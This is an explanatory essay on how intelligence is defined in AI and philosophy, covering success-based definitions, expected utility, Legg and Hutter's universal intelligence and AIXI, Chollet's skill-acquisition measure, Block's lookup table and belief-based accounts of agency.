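# What makes goal-directed action intelligent: beliefs, comparison of options and choice of goals

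## Intelligence as success in reaching goals

Researchers in artificial intelligence commonly define intelligence as the ability to reach goals. On this view, a chess program is intelligent to the extent that it wins, and a person who finds a way round every obstacle is intelligent for the same reason. Many of these researchers add that the ability must hold up in many different situations, and some that it must not use too many resources. All of these are success definitions, whether or not they mention resources.

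If intelligence is success in reaching goals, a system that reliably gets a result might count as intelligent for that alone. A thermostat reliably keeps a room at 20 degrees, but few people would call it intelligent. Perhaps this is only because it does a single thing. Or perhaps it is because the thermostat has no beliefs about the room, does not compare ways of heating it and did not choose the temperature. A system that did a great many things well without beliefs, comparison of options or choice of goals would be intelligent on the first explanation but not on the second.

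### Four success definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Those from dictionaries and psychologists tend to list human faculties such as memory, judgement and learning, while those from AI researchers mostly refer to goals. Legg and Hutter found that the definitions commonly treat intelligence as a property of an agent that interacts with an environment, relate it to the agent's success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent copes when goals and environments change. An agent here is any system that acts on its environment, and the environment is whatever the agent observes and affects. They combined these features into a one-sentence definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and also devised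 a formula for it.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, defined intelligence more briefly in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" (McCarthy, 2007). The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve goals, such as physical strength and money. McCarthy did not think this definition settled the matter, because nobody could yet describe in general which computational procedures deserve to be called intelligent.

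Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains each part of the phrase. Optimization is the power to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, steered the board towards positions it labelled as wins, while Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from Deep Blue, and also from bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at hives and dams and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes engineers from natural selection, which also produces good designs in many domains but takes far longer.

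Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gives the idea a mathematical form. In the account of it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, an agent is a function *f* that takes in the sequence of things the agent has perceived and returns an action. Such a function is usually known as a policy: a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. The agent acts in some class of environments **E**, and a performance measure *U* scores the sequence of states that results. Write V(*f*, **E**, *U*) for the score that the policy can expect on average. The perfectly rational agent is then the policy with the highest expected score:

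$$f_{opt} = \arg\max_f V(f, \mathbf{E}, U)$$

This expression doesn't describe what goes on inside the agent, so two systems with the same policy get the same score, however differently they arrive at their actions. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, considers this a practical advantage, because an engineer can assess a system from its behaviour without first settling what a mind is. But Molina adds that the measure of success changes with the task, so the approach provides no general test for telling intelligent systems from others.

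### Reaching a goal and reaching it cheaply

A system is effective if it reaches its goal, and efficient if it does so using little time, energy, material or computation. The four definitions treat resource use differently. Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition doesn't mention it, while Yudkowsky makes it part of the meaning of "intelligence".

Chess shows why someone might want to include efficiency in a definition of intelligence. According to McCarthy, chess programs made up for the lack of human methods by doing thousands of times as much computation as a human player, and Deep Blue did many millions of times as much. Deep Blue beat the world champion, but McCarthy took the extra computation as a sign that the designers did not understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. Judging intelligence only by effectiveness ignores this difference in computation between the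 program and the champion.

Yudkowsky's post *Optimization* proposes a way to quantify the distinction. It uses the fraction of possible outcomes that the system would rank at least as high as the one it brought about. This fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done at least as well, and the system's optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction. If one in a million outcomes ranks that high, the system's optimization power is about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. As Yudkowsky concedes, nobody can calculate the figure exactly outside small, formal problems.

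The number of bits does not take into account the resources used to reach a goal. A commenter under the post pointed out that if effort does not matter, the best method is usually to try every possibility in turn. To correct for this, Yudkowsky proposed dividing the bits by the resources used. Without some such correction, natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers, even though it has had 3.85 billion years to work.

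Dividing the bits achieved by the resources used is a poor correction. In Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same for both, but an 80-bit target is about a trillion times rarer than a 40-bit one, and Yudkowsky accepts that the second mind is probably much better designed. Most teachers similarly seem to consider a pupil who solves a hard problem in an hour cleverer than one who can solve only easy problems but needs a minute for each. Systems can still be partially ranked, because of two systems with equal resources, the one that does better is the more intelligent.

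Russell avoids the division by holding the machine fixed. His standard, bounded optimality, picks out the program that would score highest among all those that could run on a given machine. Efficiency needs no separate term, because a program that wastes the machine's time will score lower than one that doesn't. Perfect rationality is the wrong standard for any real player, because finding a flawless chess move, for example, is easy to specify but impossible to do in the time available.

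### Expected utility

An agent seldom knows for certain what its actions will lead to. The usual way of scoring an uncertain option, an option being an action or plan that the agent represents as open to it, is expected utility: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an option *i* with possible outcomes *j*,

$$E_i = \sum_j p^i_j\, U^i_j$$

where *p* is the probability of the outcome given that option and *U* is its value to the agent.

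Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give the example of a lecturer who can walk to campus or take the bus, and who puts the chance of rain at 0.8. Getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise of walking is worth +5, so a walk in the rain is worth −5 and a dry walk +5. The expected utility of walking is therefore (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, and the lecturer should take the bus if it scores higher than that. Adlam and colleagues give no figure for the bus. If it scores 0, because it involves neither exercise nor getting wet, walking is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is below one half. A better weather forecast could then change the decision without any change in what the lecturer cares about.

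People rarely do this arithmetic and often fail to pick the option that would score highest. Adlam and colleagues treat the formula as an idealization that captures the rough form of many decisions. Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, makes the related point that decision theory is normative. It describes how an agent with certain knowledge and preferences ought to act, so psychological evidence that people act otherwise does not refute it.

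The formula also takes the values as given. It cannot show that someone who minds a soaking twice as much as they enjoy the exercise has the wrong priorities. Philosophers use the term instrumental rationality for the ability to choose suitable means to whatever goals one has. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. If the lecturer cares about teaching for its own sake, reaching campus is an instrumental goal, and so is catching the bus. An agent can be very good at finding instrumental goals, and quick to drop them when they stop being useful, without ever considering whether its final goal is worth having.

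### From the thermostat to the utility-based agent

Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig rank agents by sophistication. Their ranking shows which internal parts engineers add so that a system can succeed at more tasks.

The simple reflex agent ranks lowest. It responds to what it senses at the moment by fixed rules. For example, a thermostat turns on the heat when the temperature falls below a set point, and a basic robot vacuum turns when it meets an obstacle. Reflexes can also produce behaviour that looks goal-directed. The robots that Rodney Brooks built around 1990 did this through many simple reactive processes running side by side, with no central control and no mental representations that an observer could identify.

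Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarizes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that whether a thermostat has a goal depends on who is asking. The resident of a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism. For Sutton, a goal-seeking system is one that people understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its workings. On that account, having a goal is a relation between a system and an observer, so goals are easy to attribute, and a definition of intelligence as success in reaching them applies very widely. To exclude the thermostat, the definition has to require success across a range of goals, because the thermostat reaches its single goal reliably and with few resources.

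A model-based reflex agent keeps some record of the world beyond what it currently senses. A vacuum cleaner of this type records where it has been and does not clean the same patch twice. It still follows rules, but the rules can also use this record, which may or may not match the room.

A goal-based agent uses its model to look ahead. Adlam and colleagues describe Russell and Norvig's example of a self-driving taxi, which compares routes through the city until it finds one that gets the passenger there on time. The taxi needs a world model in the full sense, an internal representation from which it can predict the results of its actions. It must also be able to check each prediction against the goal. It will accept any route that gets the passenger there on time, however expensive or uncomfortable.

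The utility-based agent compares routes by giving each possible outcome a score that combines time, cost and comfort, and takes the route with the highest expected utility. This is useful whenever goals conflict or success is uncertain. For example, testing only whether a route arrives on time does not show whether a much lower fare is worth a slightly later arrival. Russell and Norvig also describe a learning agent, which improves with experience.

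Müller's example of animals at a window follows a similar order. A fly keeps bumping into the glass on its way to the light. A cobra tries to avoid the obstacle, a cat may remember it from last time and take another path, a chimpanzee may see that a stone would break it, and a human may look for the key. All of them want to get past the glass, but they differ in how much they can represent about it and in how many ways of dealing with it occur to them. No agent in either series acquires a new final goal, though. The utility-based taxi, for example, weighs comfort against cost but cannot evaluate whether it should be driving passengers.

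### What success might leave out

The proposals for enriching the success definition reduce to three. The first is that an intelligent agent must act on beliefs. A belief, or conviction, is a state that represents how things are and guides action. The second is option evaluation, which requires the agent to predict what each option would lead to and compare the results before it acts. The third is goal selection, which means forming, choosing or revising goals. It matters greatly whether these goals are instrumental or final. The taxi already selects instrumental goals every time it picks a street to aim for.

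Some authors hold that such capacities belong in the definition of intelligence itself. Müller argues that general intelligence includes reflection on which goals matter now, such as food or shelter, and on which goals one ought to pursue at all. In *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, Kugele and Franklin (2020) require an agent to have its own agenda, thought that can detach from present stimuli, and representations that connect to real things in the world. The agent doesn't have to choose its own goals, since a program that learns to maximize a reward signal meets the agenda requirement even if a programmer chose the signal. Kugele and Franklin support their case with human disorders. People with impaired forethought are impulsive, and people who lose track of what their thoughts refer to become disoriented or deluded. These disorders are good evidence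 about what human intelligence relies on, but weaker evidence about machines, which might achieve intelligence in some other way.

Another answer is that the success definition needs no addition, because nothing could succeed widely enough without these capacities. Legg and Hutter made this argument about learning and understanding, which they regarded as implicit in their definition. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that the pursuit of reward is sufficient to produce knowledge, learning and perception. Sutton, a co-author, told AIhub that a system with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition". Kugele and Franklin's argument for detached thought is partly of this type, since they doubt that purely reactive systems could ever cope with open-ended environments. If they are right, a success definition would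 already exclude such systems.

The third answer treats the extra conditions as requirements for agency rather than intelligence. Adlam and colleagues require agents to have a world model and to compare alternatives, but they allow that other fields may need a looser concept of agency. On this view, a system could be highly intelligent while barely meeting these conditions for agency, or meet them without being very intelligent.

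Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "intelligent". Yudkowsky is impatient with that part because he thinks a machine able to carry out vast engineering projects would matter just as much if people declined to call it intelligent. But the claim that wide success requires beliefs or comparison of options could be false, and proofs and experiments can count for or against it. The answer may also differ among the three capacities. For example, beliefs could turn out to be indispensable for success in rich environments while the choice of final goals contributes nothing to it.

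## How success is scored and what the score leaves out

An agent may do well in one environment and badly in another, so anyone who defines intelligence as success in many environments needs a rule for combining the results. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the best-known rule, which turns their one-sentence definition into a formula. The formula contains no term for beliefs, comparison of options or choice of goals. If it still ranks agents sensibly, that counts in favour of defining intelligence by success alone.

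### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of a policy π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the score. The sum runs over every environment μ in the set E, which contains all the environments a computer could in principle simulate, including those with random events. V is the total reward the policy can expect to collect in μ. A reward is a number that the environment sends to the agent with each observation, and Legg and Hutter require that the rewards in an environment never add up to more than 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity.

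Goals enter the formula through the rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. A more intelligent agent would also keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as right, so they implicitly test whether people use the razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on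 Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

Adding up scores across many environments also helps to separate intelligence from luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. Any intelligent player will be saying yes every time by the thirteenth note, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Yes was still the more intelligent answer, and the formula can reflect this because environments in which the pattern continues are simpler and so get more weight.

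A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward of policy A | Reward of policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Policy A scores (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.5) + (0.125 × 0.1) = 0.5875, and policy B scores 0.5125. A scores higher even though B earns more in two of the three environments, because A earns more in the one with the greatest weight.

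Deep Blue gets a low score for a similar reason. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action, would score higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. The formula has no term for planning, but looking ahead raises the score further in environments where it earns more reward. In another of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that considers the next two rewards climbs up.

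### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter measure complexity relative to a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Suppose a second reference machine reverses the complexities in the toy case, so that environment 1 has 3 bits and environment 3 has 1 bit. Policy A now scores 0.2875 and policy B scores 0.70, so B counts as more intelligent, although neither policy has changed.

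The choice of universal machine can change how Υ ranks agents. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translating program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to a complexity. A translator of a few thousand bits is negligible when the shortest description of some data is a billion bits long. But complexity is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so each added bit halves the weight. A change of two bits reversed the toy ranking, and a translator of 100 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

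In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be if the machine is not chosen carefully. They describe an environment where one first action leads to "heaven", with the highest reward forever, and any other leads to "hell", with no reward. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On such a machine, every policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other policy scores below 0.001, no matter what they do afterwards. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

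Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine, so these machines can't be ruled out merely because it seems contrived for them to have a very short program for such a peculiar world. One could require that a standard machine be able to simulate the chosen one with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is relative to the machine. It can still be useful, just as a school can sensibly rank its pupils once it has decided how much each subject counts. But a definition based on success needs a judgement about which environments matter, and nobody has yet derived one mathematically.

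### AIXI

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score for a given reference machine. AIXI first assigns every computable environment a probability based on its simplicity. After each observation and reward, it rules out the environments that conflict with what has happened and raises the probability of those that fit. It then considers everything that might follow from each available action, including its own later actions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. This is the same as maximizing expected utility, with reward in place of utility. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, so it serves only as an ideal.

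A definition of intelligence based on success might leave out beliefs, comparison of options and choice of goals. AIXI has the first two. Its probabilities are beliefs about which environment it is in, and it compares all its options before every action. But it doesn't choose its final goal, because its reward comes from outside. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal with treats. In a narrow sense the animal's goal is always to get more treats, but the trainer can give them for any trick.

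AIXI's beliefs can also be badly wrong and stay wrong. Leike and Hutter give it what they call a dogmatic prior, under which it is almost certain that departing from a particular policy leads to hell. As long as that policy earns tolerable rewards, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that the belief is false. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does the same, which is worse than random guessing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) says that extra exploration can relieve the problem. For example, the agent can pick an environment at random according to its current probabilities and act for a while as if it were the real one. An agent that has beliefs and compares options can therefore still fail because it never tests what it believes.

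### Bits of optimization and efficiency of learning

Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their formula. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, people would not consider it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. An agent that learns slowly still loses reward while it learns, so the formula penalizes wasted experience but not wasted computation. Two other measures include efficiency explicitly.

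Yudkowsky's measure counts bits of optimization, which depend on how rare the achieved outcome is among the possible ones, and then accounts for the resources used. The number of bits depends on a baseline. *How to measure optimisation power* questions what counts as a random try, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead uses a default distribution, which can describe what would happen if the agent did nothing. A gardener who grows a tomato has achieved an enormous number of bits compared with a random arrangement of atoms, but may have achieved only one or two compared with an untended garden where tomatoes often grow anyway.

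Commenters on Yudkowsky's post *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the number of bits often does not match the difficulty of the task. A program that must output ten million identical bits has only two correct outputs, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. Far more sequences would play as a pleasant song, so writing one scores fewer bits but is much harder. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads can score about one bit at most, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a vast structure around the sun to check that the coin is gone.

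Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He could then bring about far less likely outcomes than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied to such worries that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in a single domain. Dividing by resources does little to exclude the password, since typing it takes almost no resources. Requiring success across domains may not exclude it either, because money is useful for so many goals. The example seems to show that how an agent got its power matters, and the bits do not measure that.

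Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) addresses this by measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. The contribution of each task to a system's intelligence is roughly

$$\text{expected value of}\quad \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

multiplied by the value that the evaluator places on the task. Priors are the share of the solution already present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, so repetition of what it already knows doesn't count. Generalization difficulty, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the solution that the system can get neither from its starting state nor from the simplest rule that fits the training examples.

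Chollet illustrates the last quantity with points on a line. A learner sees that the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores every example and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. A learner that keeps only the simplest rule that fits the examples it has seen can therefore fail on new ones.

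Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.2 units of experience and the other needs 0.5, their ratios are 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task. A program whose designers have built in the solution scores close to zero however well it performs. Chollet therefore distinguishes intelligence from skill. A network trained to play one game has skill, but any intelligence belongs to the algorithm that trained it.

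The formula covers only efficient use of information, though Chollet mentions that computation, time, energy and risk could be added. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. There is some reason for the doubt, since an expert who has stopped learning but solves hard problems every day with what she already knows seems to be using her intelligence and not only its products. The ARC-AGI benchmarks apply Chollet's definition through sets of puzzles meant to be easy for people and resistant to memorization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that these benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence.

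### Wang's alternative

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Adaptation here refers more to effort than to outcome, so a doctor who makes the best use of poor test results and ten minutes of thinking time acts intelligently even if the patient dies. Monett and Lewis surveyed researchers and engineers on nine definitions, and 56% agreed with Wang's, the highest share for any of the nine.

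Wang disagrees most clearly with Legg and Hutter about AIXI. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it does not meet Wang's condition of insufficient resources. Legg and Hutter consider such conditions either superfluous or wrong. If resources are always limited, the definition need not say so. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful form of computation, it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent. It would be equally odd, though, to ignore success altogether. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success a slightly larger role because people consider it when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

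### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging typed messages, yet it seems to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter concede that the same objection applies to Υ and to any other measure based only on external behaviour.

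Leike and Hutter use a version of Υ in which later rewards count for less. Under this measure, a machine could follow a table that lists what AIXI would do in every possible history of the first *k* steps, then repeat some arbitrary action. For a large enough *k*, the remaining rewards hardly matter, so the machine's score comes as close to AIXI's as one likes. The machine has no beliefs about its environment and compares nothing before it acts, so a near-perfect score does not logically require either capacity.

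Legg and Hutter are untroubled by this, because they think a measure of intelligence should be neutral about mechanism. They want powerful and flexible machines, and a table that solved a huge range of problems would be one, however inefficient. They give a similar answer to John Searle, who argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. If understanding improves performance in some environment, Υ already reflects it. If it makes no difference in any environment, Legg and Hutter do not see how one would define it. The same argument could be made about beliefs and comparison of options.

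Neutrality lets people score a human, a crow and a program on one scale before they agree on what a mind is. A customer who wants a machine that works need not care what is inside it. But the question of what makes an action intelligent is partly about how the action came about, so a measure that cannot distinguish thinking from looking up an answer leaves out something important. Some researchers have wanted tests to include this distinction. Dowe, for example, proposed adding to the Turing test a requirement that the machine have a compressed representation of its subject, which would exclude a lookup table.

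The other reply to Block is that no such table could exist. Adlam and colleagues note that even the choice between walking and taking the bus would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals. If the input came from a camera, a single frame of a million pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, could take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. A system that copes with many situations must instead encode how the value of an action depends on the circumstances, for instance that rain makes walking less attractive. Adlam and colleagues also cite proofs that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their environment.

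The argument that the table would be too large to exist is convincing about real machines. It supports the view that, in practice, a machine needs something like beliefs to succeed widely, so a definition of intelligence based on success may not need to mention them. But it doesn't settle whether the table would be intelligent if it did exist. The table would score almost nothing on Chollet's measure, because it starts with every solution and has nothing to learn.

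### Can any behaviour count as success?

If an observer may choose the goal after seeing the behaviour, any behaviour can be counted as a success, so defining intelligence as success doesn't distinguish intelligent behaviour from any other. A terrible chess player could be credited with the goal of losing, or a stone with the goal of staying where it is. More generally, any policy maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows that policy and 0 to all others.

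Leike and Hutter proved a related result about rewards, that every policy is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The result holds because whenever a rival departs from a given policy, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival from that moment on. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Hutter had earlier shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but since every policy is, this doesn't count in AIXI's favour.

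Fixing the goals before looking at the behaviour avoids this problem. Υ does this by including all computable environments and weighting them by simplicity. An environment that rewards one long, arbitrary list of actions usually needs a long program to describe the list, so it has little weight. A simple environment can reward a simple policy such as doing nothing, but a similarly simple one punishes it, and the two roughly cancel out. This works only with a sensible reference machine. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors are, in effect, reference machines that give enormous weight to an environment that rewards one particular policy.

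Yudkowsky suggested another test in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Attributing a goal is informative if it takes fewer words than describing the behaviour, which is more likely when the same goal explains what the agent does on several problems. For example, "Kasparov wants to win" helps to predict the results of thousands of games, while "the stone wants to lie there" adds nothing to "the stone lies there". A commenter raised a harder case, the principle of least action in physics, which is a short rule that predicts the paths of planets. The commenter could never find a path that satisfied the rule better than the actual one, and wondered whether this made the principle infinitely intelligent. The best answer seems to be to require success at many different goals, since the planets satisfy one fixed rule and cannot be given another.

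### Where the goals come from

None of these measures requires the agent to choose its own goals. Legg and Hutter put the goals in the environment, Yudkowsky starts from a given order of preferences, and Chollet explicitly declines to model why a system should try to acquire skill. Legg and Hutter do this partly for convenience, and they admit that rewards such as pain are internal in humans. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly, but the agent still wouldn't choose what that system rewards.

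*A Matter of Time* (2026) modifies Chollet's measure by multiplying learning efficiency by viability, which reflects how well a system maintains the conditions for its own existence. A system that learns modestly but sustains itself may then be more of an agent, in the biological sense, than a high-performing system specified by outsiders. The modified measure builds in one goal, survival, and does not assess whether a system can choose among goals. The claim is also more about agency than intelligence.

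Ignoring an agent's own goals can distort its score. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of researchers comparing people with an AI system on a puzzle game. The system only tries to get points, while a person may sacrifice some points to have more fun. Similarly, a child who dislikes marshmallows will do badly on a test that offers marshmallows as the reward for patience. In both cases, lack of interest lowers the score and can be mistaken for lack of ability. This is a good reason to find out what an agent wants before scoring it, but not by itself a reason to think that choosing goals is part of being intelligent.

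Chen compares six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward maximization, adaptation to the environment, efficiency of learning and ability to predict. Chen judges them by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's standards for a good scientific definition, which should stay close to the ordinary concept, be exact, be fruitful for research and be simple. Reward maximization is simple, but the total reward does not show whether the agent foresaw the result or was lucky. Adaptation is too broad, because viruses that infect several species adapt very well. Efficiency of learning awkwardly implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up, since children learn faster than adults. Chen also objects that it assumes unlimited data, which seems unfair to Chollet, whose formula divides by the experience used.

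Prediction does better in Chen's comparison, partly because it is easy to test and helps to explain planning. But a weather forecasting system predicts without being intelligent, and someone who foresees rain but leaves their umbrella at home has predicted as well as someone who takes one. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit has to result from the prediction, which rules out luck and, presumably, Block's table. Chen divides the ability to benefit into thinking of possible actions and judging the value of the states they lead to. A student who thinks of ten solutions to a problem is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who stops at two, but only if the first student can tell which is best.

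This definition includes something close to beliefs and comparison of options, but leaves the choice of values to the agent or to whatever shaped it. Someone who gives up their own comfort for their family can be acting intelligently, given what they care about. Chen had earlier considered a more direct amendment, under which adaptation would count as intelligent only if it was based on the individual's beliefs and desires. This was closer to the ordinary concept of intelligence, but Chen rejected it as too inexact and too hard to test. The requirement that benefits result from predictions is also hard to test, because a system that predicts and one that merely reacts may behave identically in all the tests there is time to run.

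## Acting on beliefs

A system that predicts can behave just like one that merely reacts, but their failures have different explanations. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes a mouse that sees a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict that it will run to the cheese. If someone has replaced the cheese with yellow wax, the mouse still runs there and gets nothing to eat, and the natural explanation is that it believed the wax was cheese.

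If intelligent action requires beliefs, it must depend on what the agent thinks is true. The action then changes when the agent's belief changes, even if the facts don't, and stays the same if the facts change without the agent noticing. This helps to separate bad information from bad judgement. A lecturer who walks because she trusts a wrong forecast gets just as wet as one who expects rain, hates it and walks anyway for no reason, but she hasn't chosen badly and the other lecturer has.

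A belief explains an action only in combination with a desire. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that this could make explanations too easy. One could claim that a screaming animal wants to eat an eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle fall dead. We can reject such explanations because an animal's beliefs have to fit what it could have learned through its senses, and its desires mostly stay the same from day to day, apart from changes with an obvious cause such as a large meal.

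The requirement is still weak if any misleading internal signal counts as a false belief. A candle under a thermostat will make it turn off the heating in a cold room, and one could say the thermostat "believed" the room was warm. Bennett proposes a stricter test. If an animal gives a certain cry whenever it sees a dark patch in the sky, a fixed response to the patch is enough to explain the cry. But if it gives the same cry after dozens of different sights, sounds and smells that have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a predator, the simplest explanation is that the animal thinks a predator is nearby. The thermostat fails this test because a single kind of stimulus explains everything it does.

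### Graded and full belief

Beliefs can be graded or full. A graded belief has a strength, which philosophers usually express as a probability, like the lecturer's 0.8 for rain. Someone with a full belief treats something as settled. The lecturer sets off for campus without assigning a probability to its still being where it was yesterday.

Lotteries are a problem for the idea that a full belief is simply a graded belief above some threshold, such as 0.99. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. Someone who followed the threshold rule would fully believe that each ticket will lose, and also that one will win. What people treat as settled also seems to depend on the stakes. Someone may take it for granted that the oven is off when they go out for ten minutes, but go back to check before a holiday, despite being just as confident that it is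 off.

Calculating expected utility requires graded beliefs. Full beliefs save effort, because the agent can ignore every possibility that it has ruled out. AIXI never needs to save effort, but every real machine does, so either kind of belief would satisfy a reasonable requirement that an agent have beliefs.

### Beliefs as internal states

On the most straightforward account, a belief is a state inside the agent that represents something and helps cause the agent's actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* describes one version, common-sense functionalism. If a dog named Fido believes that the cat is up the tree, his brain contains a state that plays the role beliefs play in everyday explanations. Seeing the cat produces this state, and together with his desire to catch the cat, it makes him bark at the tree. The state can persist after the cat has slipped away,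 which explains why he keeps barking.

Many functionalists add that the state has parts, like a sentence, with one part for the cat, one for the tree and one for the relation between them. Robert Stalnaker objects that people confidently ascribe beliefs to dogs, though they could only guess at the structure of states in dogs' brains. Elisabeth Camp objects that if the parts could be rearranged, a dog who can think that he is chasing a cat should also be able to think that a cat is chasing him, and perhaps he can't. But these objections apply only to the sentence-like structure. A state could carry information and guide action as a map does, without parts that correspond to words.

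### The intentional stance

Dennett avoids claims about what is inside the agent. He compares three ways of predicting a chess computer. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of nature to work out what the circuits will do, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that nothing breaks. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent does better to take the intentional stance and ask what the best move would be, given the computer's goals and information about the board.

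Dennett calls something an intentional system if ascribing beliefs and desires to it is a good way to predict it. He regards doubts about whether a chess computer *really* has beliefs as misplaced. The predictions are the same whether one speaks of its beliefs or its "information-store", and a player who refuses to ascribe beliefs to it can still expect to lose.

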